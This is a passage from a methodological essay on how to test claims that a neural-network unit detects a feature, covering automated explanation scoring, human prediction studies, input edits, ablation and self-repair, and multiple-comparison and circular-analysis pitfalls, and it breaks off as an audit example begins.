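Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the whole procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the activation on each token of test passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and said that most of the explanations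 scored poorly. It also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored 0.8 or higher. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the explanation. The two rates given earlier, 64% and 50%, come from these two sets, and the average F1 score was 0.56. One neuron that supposedly detected days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

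High scores were possible because Bills and colleagues had used only ten test passages per neuron, five strongly activating and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation covers is wrong. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages contains it, so the mistake would almost never affect the score.

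Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 had original scores between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with F1, so this result doesn't show that the scores were useless for the other neurons.

Newer methods give the language model an easier task. Korznikov and colleagues used detection, in which the model judges which passages activate the unit, and Heap and colleagues used fuzzing, in which it judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. These methods are also cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 units would cost $1,300 with its pipeline and Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

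### Scoring well without reading the explanation

The way researchers build a test can reveal the answers. Chen studied stored fuzzing tests for 500 SAE units on Neuronpedia, a public database of such units. Most activating passages were 17 tokens long and centred on the token with the highest activation. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838.

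Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks on inactive passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would not clearly beat the language models. But a rule that only counted the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969 because inactive passages had more of them.

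The result makes 0.838 unimpressive by itself on these tests, but none of this shows that the language models exploited the marks. Chen found only 11 activating passages per model in which the middle token was unmarked, and the models still accepted nine or ten of those.

The passages that Bills and colleagues used have a similar problem. A rule that predicted activity on every token of the five strongest passages, and none elsewhere, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. The comparison isn't fair, because GPT-4 was not told which passages were the strongest, but it shows that a correlation of 0.2 doesn't require knowing which tokens activate a neuron.

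Giving the language model another unit's explanation is an easy control to run. Chen tried this on ordinary web text, with the most strongly activating token at a random position in each activating passage. Predictions by a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the activations when it was given the unit's own explanation and 0.013 when it was given another unit's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations therefore contained information about the units, though the predictions were far from accurate.

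*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful design than most. The examples for writing explanations and for testing them come from separate articles, and the activating examples cover the whole range of activations. To make the test harder, some of the inactive examples activate another SAE unit with a similar direction. Two language models write explanations, and each tests the other's. The score is still AUC, which often misses explanations that are too broad, but the harder examples should expose some of these.

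### Would the same unit score well again?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated automatic scoring with different text collections, different random draws of activating examples, different explaining models and different wordings of the same explanation. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between units. A share of 1 would mean that each unit always got the same score, and they count 0.75 or more as good.

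With only the explanations reworded, the share for detection was 0.82 in one language model and 0.93 in the other. With new examples drawn from the same collection, it was only 0.18 and 0.07. For predicted activations, as in the method of Bills and colleagues, it was about zero. The ten best units in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, although the average score over all units hardly changed.

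Small tests make this worse. With the 14 passages per unit in *SAEBench*, one wrong answer changes the score by 0.07.

Averaging over several draws would help. If the share for one draw is ρ and the errors in different draws are independent, the share for an average of k draws is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Reaching 0.75 takes 14 draws when ρ = 0.18 and 40 when ρ = 0.07. Using enough draws matters most for a claim about a single unit, particularly a unit the researcher picked because it scored well. The average score of a few hundred units can be stable after one draw.

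Changing the text collection also changed the scores a lot. Different subject matter may explain part of this, since a unit that responds to legal terms will behave differently on computer code. But the top ten changed just as much between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text, where subject matter is a less likely explanation.

### People predicting activations

Researchers can test an explanation made of images without putting it into words, by showing the images to people and asking them to predict what else will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine with very low activations. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate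 it strongly.

Ten participants were right 82% of the time with images made by activation maximisation and 92% of the time with real photographs, and they answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with activation-maximisation images and 91% of the time with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

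The new photographs were held out, but like the reference photographs, they came from the two extremes of the activation range. Someone who saw the clocks among the strongest images for curve neuron 3b:379 and concluded that it detects clocks would probably do well, because the right answer would often be another clock. A high score therefore shows that the strongest images have something recognisable in common, but not that people have identified what the unit detects.

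Even with less extreme photographs, this kind of choice wouldn't reveal an explanation that is too broad. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, suppose someone is shown one random active input and one random inactive input. If they always chose the input with the feature, and guessed when both or neither had it, they would be right 87% of the time (the same as the AUC), even though only 22.5% of inputs with the feature activate the unit.

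Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a task in which knowing "clock" would help much less. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, then covered part of each with a square, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

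Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% with optimised images. Real photographs helped about as much as optimised images, as did photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, which requires no knowledge of the unit, gave 63%, so the right baseline is well above 50%. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants, which suggests that carelessness was not the main reason for the low accuracy.

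Larger models have not made this easier. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on units from nine vision models and collected over 130,000 answers. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. With real photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs in the study, than on InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. Real photographs helped more than optimised images for all nine models, including one trained to be robust, although robust training made the optimised images more useful.

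The largest of these models is small by current standards, so the study can't rule out that much larger ones are different. The 80% is also a best case, because the two photographs again had extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations.

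## Changing the input and the network to test the claim

Natural inputs that contain a feature usually differ from other inputs in other ways too, so a good score on held-out inputs doesn't show that the feature itself raises the activation. To test this, a researcher has to change the feature and keep the rest of the input the same. The researcher can also switch the unit off, but that tests a separate claim about what the network uses the unit for.

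### Matched pairs and tuning curves

A matched pair is two inputs that differ only in whether they contain the feature. The researcher makes the pair by adding the feature to an input or removing it, then compares the two activations. For example, BERT's neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. One could replace "song" with "poem" in each question and keep everything else, including the nested quotation marks. If the activation hardly changed, the neuron would not be responding to songs.

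When two features usually occur together, the researcher needs all four combinations. Suppose that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs on grass. At least four kinds of unit could produce this result:

| What the unit responds to | Dog on grass | Dog indoors | Empty lawn | Empty room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Either one | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
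| Only both together | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Invented activations.*

A dog on grass activates all four units equally, so dogs and grass could recur in the explanations of any of them. Testing the units on a dog indoors and on an empty lawn is enough to tell the units apart.

Pasting a dog into an image also adds a sharp outline and covers part of the background, and either change can affect the activation. Each pair of images therefore needs a control edit, such as a suitcase of the same size pasted in the same place. If dogs raise the activation by 6 on average and suitcases raise it by 5, only about 1 of the increase is due to the dogs themselves. The researcher should decide in advance what result would refute the claim, such as dogs raising the activation no more than suitcases do.

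Adding a feature and removing it can lead to different conclusions about what a unit detects. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of c and k, the earlier measures of how much an image resembles a cat and a car. Adding a cat to an empty street activates the unit, but removing the cat from a picture that also shows a car may not change the activation. If removing a feature has no effect, that counts against the claim only if nothing else in the input could be activating the unit. Adding a feature without effect can also mislead, because the unit's value before the ReLU may have risen but stayed below zero.

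A tuning curve extends the matched pair to many values. The researcher varies one property, such as the orientation of a line, keeps the others fixed, and plots the unit's activation against that property. If the unit detects vertical lines, the curve should peak at vertical and fall on both sides. A flat curve or a peak at another angle would refute the claim. Repeating the measurement with other colours and sizes shows whether the peak depends on them.

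*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons in InceptionV1 that activate where fine texture meets coarse texture, even when there is no object boundary. Because these neurons also often activate at the boundaries of objects, "object boundary" could easily recur in their explanations, even though it is the wrong label.

### The evidence for curve detectors

The ten curve neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 are among the most closely studied units. Cammarata and colleagues report in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to study them for a week, but the work took months.

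The curves that activation maximisation produced are, by themselves, evidence only that an explanation recurs, but the ten neurons also serve as controls for each other. The same method gave each neuron a curve with its own orientation, so the method can't have determined the orientation. However, these images show only what activates a neuron most, and the neuron might respond weakly to something quite different.

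A set of top images cannot reveal a second kind of input that activates a neuron only weakly, so Cammarata and colleagues examined photographs from the whole range of activations for one neuron, 3b:379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Its strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimised image. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. Curves turned by more than 45 degrees gave the most negative values before the ReLU. This gradual change is evidence against such a second kind of input being common.

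The hand-labelled images supported this, since the labels separated fairly cleanly by activation. But a single co-author, Cammarata, did all the labelling. Cammarata didn't see the activations, but began to see afterimages of curves after looking at so many.

Many of the top photographs show clocks, so the team also checked which part of each image mattered. They multiplied the activations in the preceding layer by the neuron's weights and generated an image that activates the same combination of earlier neurons. The generated images showed curves, even for many photographs labelled as having none, which suggests that the labels missed some faint curves. But the neuron's weights may follow the shape of a curve, in which case multiplying by them could make almost any photograph look slightly curved. Photographs that leave the neuron inactive would be a useful control.

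Cammarata and colleagues' artificial curves avoid this problem because they contain no clocks. The curves that produced the strongest activation in a neuron resembled its optimised image. Colour and fill made little difference, and the neurons responded across a wide range of radii. Even a straight edge, the extreme case, activated them partially, but only in a narrow band of orientations.

The neurons might still have responded to any bent shape, so the team also tested them with drawings of angles. An angle activated a neuron when one side lined up with the neuron's preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. The strongest activation rose with each step as the team rounded off the angles. If sharp angles had activated the neurons as strongly as smooth arcs, "curve detector" would have been too narrow a label.

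The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. A test with only one or two drawings could therefore easily have given the wrong answer.

The team rotated natural images and measured how the ten neurons responded. Each neuron's activation follows a roughly bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron becomes inactive, another becomes active. Rotating a photograph keeps its objects, colours and textures, so a neuron that detected any of these should respond at most angles. The ten preferred orientations have some gaps between them, which other neurons in the layer help fill by responding to curves in two orientations.

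All of this evidence concerns how the neurons respond to particular images, and the weights can show why they respond that way. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces how the network builds curve neurons from simpler neurons for lines and edges. If the weights combine short lines along an arc, we have reason to expect the same response to untested curves, whichever dataset the original photographs came from. This argument depends on labelling the earlier neurons correctly, but a researcher can check every step because the curve neurons are only a few layers from the pixels.

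The team then built a small network by hand, choosing the weights according to this account instead of training them. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, over a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce most of the measured tuning, which is more specific than the name "curve detector", since that name could fit many mechanisms. It doesn't prove that InceptionV1 works in exactly the same way, and the hand-built version worked less well with colours and textures.

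*Curve Detectors* gives less direct evidence that later layers use these neurons. The next layer, 4a, has neurons for spirals and object boundaries, which could plausibly depend on curves. Large weights from the right curve neurons to a spiral neuron would show that the spiral neuron receives their information, and switching those curve neurons off would show whether it needs that information. Evidence that it receives or needs the information would count against the possibility that the curve neurons respond correctly but have no effect on later layers.

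Curves are an unusually favourable case because anyone can draw one with an exact orientation and radius. There are no such exact values for sarcasm, or for being a good photograph of a shop. Labels become harder to choose just one layer later. Neuron 4a:406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles, until dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

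### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

For many features of text, the closest equivalent to drawing a curve is inserting a few words into an unrelated passage. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this method to test units that other researchers might call "reasoning features". For each layer they studied, they ranked SAE units by how much more strongly they activated on worked reasoning than on ordinary text, and kept the top 100. These units might detect reasoning, or just words that are common in it, such as "wait" and "let".

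They took 64-token passages from ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activated the unit. They tried eight ways of inserting them, including placing three tokens at the beginning, and used whichever had the largest effect. They measured the effect as the rise in average activation divided by its standard deviation.

Across the main experiments, 45–90% of units responded to the insertion, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and 23–66% showed large effects of at least 0.8. Few of even the small effects can be due to chance. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error is about 0.06, so an effect of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. But Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages with unaltered ones, so some of the effect may come from inserting any tokens at all. In one configuration, putting tokens at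 the beginning worked best for 69.7% of units. Inserting random tokens in the same place would be a good control.

The insertions also didn't fully reproduce the response to reasoning. In the same configuration, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning. The paper describes the last two as parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertion covered only about a third of the difference between ordinary text and reasoning.

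Ma and colleagues then had the language model Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples for 248 units that the insertions had barely affected. Gemini proposed what each unit detects, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and reworded passages of reasoning to keep their meaning but leave the unit inactive. One unit was active on "First, I should consider the importance of consistency" and on a description of someone who "thoroughly organized" cables, but not on a plain solution to a subtraction problem. It seems to detect a first-person way of writing about a procedure rather than reasoning in general.

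None of the 248 units passed, even though the model could make up to 50 attempts of each kind and needed only three successes. This is strong evidence against many of the broad labels, but it is weaker than it sounds because even a very good detector could fail this test. A unit already known to detect its feature should have gone through the same procedure, to show that passing was possible.

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning describes finding the bottom board of a bookshelf by looking for holes near the edge, which many people would call practical reasoning. One rewording of a passage of reasoning just states that machine learning benefits healthcare, so a unit may be inactive on it because the reasoning is gone.

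The paper gives a plausible reason why SAEs would favour recurring words. In an idealised SAE, the sparsity penalty λ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose a word such as "wait" contributes a coefficient of 1, while everything else about the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with typical coefficients of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the word's coefficient falls to 0.75, but only about 1% of the others exceed 0.25 and remain nonzero. The layer may therefore contain the reasoning even if no single SAE unit detects it, a possibility that Ma and colleagues leave open.

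### Automated experimenters

Designing such tests by hand takes a long time, so researchers have built language-model agents to do it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which writes short programs to run experiments on a unit. It can find the 15 photographs that activate the unit most strongly, generate new images from a description, and edit existing ones. To test one neuron, for example, it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse.

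MAIA labelled 100 units in each of three vision models, and human experts labelled a quarter of those units using the same tools. To test each label, a language model wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven unrelated ones, and an image generator produced them. MAIA's labels predicted strong activation better than those of an earlier system that uses only the images that activate a unit most, and often about as well as the experts' labels. But because the comparison images were unrelated to the label, a label that was somewhat too broad could still score well.

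Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. To reduce the bias, they let MAIA use a fresh copy of the language model to describe the images without any information about the previous experiments. Cost was also an obstacle, at least initially. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending about $65 on 100 neurons of one vision model and $116 on 100 neurons of another. The first run produced no description for about 10 neurons in the first model and about 20 in the second.

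For language models, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that tests each proposed label with 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 matched texts that shouldn't, then revises the label up to four times. For one unit, the agent changed the label from knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology to informal French in technical troubleshooting. The new label combines a language, a style and a topic. Testing the unit on informal French about cooking and formal French about troubleshooting would show which of these are needed to activate it.

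The paper's main comparison is much weaker than it looks. A revised label ranked above the original for 79% of units with one language model and 83% with another. But if there are four revisions and all five labels are equally good, one of the revisions will rank first 80% of the time by chance. The chance figure would be lower for units where the agent stopped before making four revisions. A fair test would compare the original with one revision chosen in advance, on new texts.

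More freedom to experiment doesn't always help. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent work out the roles of components in six published analyses of language models. The agent did about as well as its underlying language model did when given a fixed set of results to interpret in one step. The paper also found evidence that this underlying model had memorised at least one of the published analyses, so agreement with the published answer may not show that the experiments worked.

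The agent did help to expose a doubtful label. Researchers had called one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", because it seemed to attend mainly to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may be accurate only for the original task.

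### Changing the unit instead of the input

Ablation means switching a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measuring how the network's output changes. Steering means raising the activation instead. Neither shows what activates the unit. For example, setting the Arabic-script unit to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic, but this could have happened even if the unit were also active on Hebrew.

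Newer automated systems separately test what activates a unit and how the unit affects the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that forms one hypothesis about what activates an SAE unit, another about which output words it promotes or suppresses, and a third about its function. The agent measures the unit's effects on the output in contexts that activate the unit. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, each agent writes its own texts to find a unit for a given concept. The benchmark then tests the chosen unit by both activation and steering.

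A large effect can be hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues steered three of their supposed reasoning units, one at a time, by adding twice the unit's maximum activation to the layer. The model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of multiple-choice science questions, was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is wrong for at least the first two. But these drops don't show that the units represent reasoning. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so steering the first two units probably disrupted the answers in some general way. Steering equally strongly in a random direction would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

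The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. If a unit's activation is normally between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers an input that never occurs in ordinary use, which may itself cause the damage. Setting it to 5 might barely change anything. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the dataset average as different doses of the same intervention. Trying several replacement values, including values from other real inputs, can show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

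### When other parts compensate

An ablation can have no effect even when the network uses the unit, because other parts of the network may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when the researchers switched off one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and might be expected to encourage backups.

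Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text. The compensation varied a lot between prompts. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss.

They identify two causes. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the activations to a standard size before the model calculates its output. Suppose one head contributes 3 to the correct answer and everything else contributes 4, in perpendicular directions. The combined length is 5, so after rescaling the answer's score is 3/5 + 4/5 = 1.4. Without the head, the length is 4 and the score is 4/4 = 1. The score falls by only 0.4, although the head had contributed 0.6.

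The other cause is a few neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components add. If a head adds 5 to the score and these neurons respond by subtracting 3, the net contribution is 2. When the researcher switches off the head, the neurons no longer subtract 3, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5.

Backups can completely hide a component's role. Suppose that a later unit needs a signal from at least one of two neurons, and both are active. The unit loses the signal only if both neurons are switched off, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would see no change and conclude that the network uses neither.

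This affects how to read the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that replacing the activation of a supposed year neuron in GPT-2 XL hardly changed the model's answers. The result is evidence that the model doesn't depend on that neuron alone for the year, but several neurons could carry the same information. Most of the direct evidence for compensation comes from attention heads and whole layers, so it is uncertain how often compensation hides the effect of a single neuron or SAE unit. A single neuron may also have too small an effect to measure.

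To distinguish these cases, a researcher can switch off the unit together with others that respond to the same feature, and check whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Recording how later parts of the network change each time would show whether any of them compensate. Running the same test on a component with a known effect is also useful, because if the test misses that effect, it can't establish that another unit has none.

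## Stating and judging a consistency claim

A researcher who has run some of these tests still has to decide what to claim. Several papers propose different standards for what a researcher must show to support a claim about what a unit detects.

### Published standards

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and states too few hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They show how to improve one about neurons that respond to particular features:

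- **Very weak:** such neurons are the foundation of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what "foundation" means.
- **Weak:** if responding to features matters, we should find such neurons. This could turn out false, but finding a few means little unless we know how many to expect by chance.
- **Average:** switching such neurons off lowers the network's accuracy.
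- **Strong:** switching off curve neurons lowers accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop is larger for neurons that respond more selectively to curves. If the network instead relies on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread over many neurons should do more damage.

By this standard, most consistency claims are weak. An optimised image that contains fur shows only that one image that strongly activates the unit contains fur. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. The optimised image could be a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all such images. Every run might produce that square, but it would still be wrong to call the neuron a grey square detector.

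They also say their strong hypothesis separates what is necessary from what is sufficient. But both of its experiments remove activity, which tests only whether the network needs that activity. Backups elsewhere in the network can hide this need.

Oikarinen and colleagues set a narrower standard, which concerns only how inputs affect the unit's activation. They ask researchers to test an explanation on held-out inputs, using a score that falls when a label is too broad or too narrow. They also warn that tests on generated images favour narrow labels, because the prompts record only part of what the images contain. For example, an image generated from the prompt "street" may show a dog but not be counted as an image of a dog.

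*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lets researchers choose what to explain, but recommends that they state the behaviour, the inputs, the kinds of explanation they considered and the measure of error. They should also report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with controls, and which other explanations fit equally well. The paper illustrates this last recommendation with an output that is on if either of two internal parts is on, where both parts copy the input. Keeping either part and switching off the other leaves the output correct, so "the first part", "the second part" and "both" all fit. The researcher should report all three until another experiment, such as switching each part on separately, distinguishes them. Likewise, if every photograph of a dog in the probing set also contains grass, the label should be "dogs, grass or both".

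These standards test different claims, so they can reasonably give different verdicts on the same unit. Suppose a unit in a trained language model is active on exactly the inputs that contain "Stark", and many random networks have a similar unit. The explanation predicts the activation perfectly, so it meets the standard of Oikarinen and colleagues. It fails the comparison with random networks that *Dead Salmons* recommends, and Leavitt and Morcos would call the claim weak because it is not about how the network functions.

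In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think experiments on a network's internal parts come closer to this than visualisations do, but that many still fall short because changing one feature often affects several behaviours, or works on some inputs and fails on similar ones. They also give an example where the choice of label has practical consequences. A translation model has a neuron that leads it to choose the masculine form in Spanish. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well, but only "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

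### Exploratory work

A researcher who had to meet all these standards before reporting anything would discover much less. Researchers can't run controls for a hypothesis before they think of it, and many hypotheses come from browsing images. A researcher whose plan allowed only a count of curves, for example, would have missed the cups and pans that activate neuron 4a:406. Controls also take time, and most ideas from a first look aren't worth that time. Leavitt and Morcos agree that intuition is an indispensable first step, and *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its framework.

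An exploratory result should not be presented as a confirmed one. Researchers can label it as exploratory in one sentence, such as "Fur appeared in most of the images we looked at, and we have not run controls." If a paper calls a unit "the fur detector" throughout and adds the caveat only at the end, other people will probably repeat the name without the caveat.

It can be hard to say afterwards which part of a project was exploratory. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics for months, until they no longer know which came first. To avoid this, a researcher can set some inputs aside at the start and write down a dated hypothesis before using them.

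### Choosing from thousands of units

Exploration often means searching a whole layer for units that stand out. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, none of which detects fur, and the test for fur has a false-positive rate of 5%. About 205 units will pass (4,096 × 0.05).

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. A claim about any one unit then requires a p-value of at most 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012, which keeps the chance of even one false claim at 5% or less. With B controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so each unit must be compared with about 82,000 controls. The same controls can be used for every unit, because a random direction isn't tied to any one unit, but 82,000 is still 20 times the number of units in the layer.

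A researcher who wants a list of promising units can usually tolerate a few mistakes. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among all the claims that the researcher makes. Suppose that the researcher makes ten explanations for each of the 4,096 units and for each of 999 shared random directions, and counts how many show fur:

| Explanations that show fur | Units | Random directions | p-value | Expected false units | Share of the list |
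|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | 300 | 49 | 0.05 | 205 | 68% |
| 10 of 10 | 120 | 1 | 0.002 | 8 | 7% |

*Invented results. The expected number of false units is 4,096 times the p-value.*

A researcher who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% can keep the 120 units with fur in every explanation, but not the longer list of 300. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses this rule, choosing the longest list for which the last column is no more than the accepted rate. The Bonferroni correction would have excluded all 4,096 units, because 999 controls can't give a p-value below 0.001. But the 7% depends on a single random direction. One in 999 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56%, which would mean 23 false units out of 120, so more controls would make the estimate more reliable.

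Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a different method to SAE units in the small language model Pythia-70M. Each unit gets a control called a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other units but adds no information about the label, which here is whether a film review is positive. A regression predicts the label from all the units and knockoffs. A unit that is irrelevant to the label is equally likely to get a larger or smaller weight than its knockoff. The number of units whose weights are smaller than their knockoffs' by a given margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant units have weights larger than their knockoffs' by that margin.

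Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 units and selected 129 of them at a target rate of 10%. Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions, so this particular list could contain more. The knockoffs also assume that activations are roughly Gaussian, which is doubtful for SAE units because their activations are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar treats the other 383 units as noise, although a real effect could easily be too small to pass. And a unit that helps predict whether a review is positive may respond to something else, such as the names of popular actors.

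Even with a correction, readers can't judge what is typical if they see only the units the researcher picked. Suppose the method puts fur into half of all explanations, whatever the unit. Fur will then appear in ten out of ten explanations for about one unit in 1,024, or about four units in this layer. A figure showing those four would look convincing. If it also showed 20 randomly chosen units, with fur in about half of their explanations, readers would see that the fur probably comes from the method.

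### Choosing and testing on the same inputs

A researcher who notices fur in 20 explanations and then counts fur in the same 20 is using the data twice. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how large the effect can be. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysis had three steps:

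1. They used all the data to select the points in one brain region whose activity differed between any two conditions.
2. They divided the data into a training half and a test half.
3. They used the training half to predict, for the test half, which kind of object people saw and which judgement they made.

Both predictions were right more than 90% of the time, but the same analysis did equally well on random numbers. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the points without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for the kind of object, so only the finding about the kind of object was real.

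Splitting the data didn't help at first because the test half had already influenced the selection. The same problem occurs if a researcher searches 4,096 units for the one whose activations on all 10,000 photographs best match fur, then reports that unit's score on a "held-out" half of those photographs.

A milder form of the problem occurs even when the effect is real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The difference between A and B was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the roughly five expected by chance. Likewise, a unit that does respond to fur can have an inflated score because the researcher picked it for its score.

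Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Some of the main claims in the 57 papers didn't depend on the circular analysis, and many of the distortions may have been small, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the claims were wrong.

For recurring explanations, the distortion can be large. Suppose a reader considers 50 features, each with an even chance of appearing in any explanation. On average, the most common feature will appear in about 15 of 20 explanations, but in only about 10 of 20 new ones.

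The safest remedy is to choose the feature from one set of explanations and count it in another. If data is scarce, the researcher can use cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data each time, but the selection must be redone from the beginning for each part. As a last resort, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest marking the affected results as circular. Neural network researchers should rarely need to do that, because making 20 more explanations is much easier than scanning more people.

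### Matching the wording to the tests

"Detects" can mean several things, so it is better to write a sentence that says what the tests have shown:

| Wording | What the researcher needs first |
|---|---|
| "Fur recurs in this method's explanations of the unit." | A written counting rule, at least two raters, and a total that includes failed runs |
| "Fur recurs more for this unit than for random directions." | Explanations made after choosing fur, controls with the same settings, and an allowance for the number of units searched |
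| "It does so on datasets A and B." | The same comparison with controls on each dataset, and a result that is stable when the researcher resamples the inputs |
| "Fur predicts the unit's activation on A and B." | Held-out inputs from the whole range of activations, and a score that falls for labels that are too broad or too narrow |
| "The unit responds to fur across A and B." | Edits to inputs from both datasets, where adding or removing fur changes the activation more than control edits do |

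A unit doesn't have to pass these tests in order. For example, a unit with several facets can fail the first and still pass the last. Saying that a unit "responds to fur" leaves open whether it responds to anything else, but many readers will take "fur detector" to mean that it responds only to fur.

Claiming that training produced the response still requires a separate comparison with networks that have random weights, and claiming that the network uses the unit still requires an ablation test.

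### Auditing a claim

Suppose that a paper says a unit detects fur and reports these invented results:

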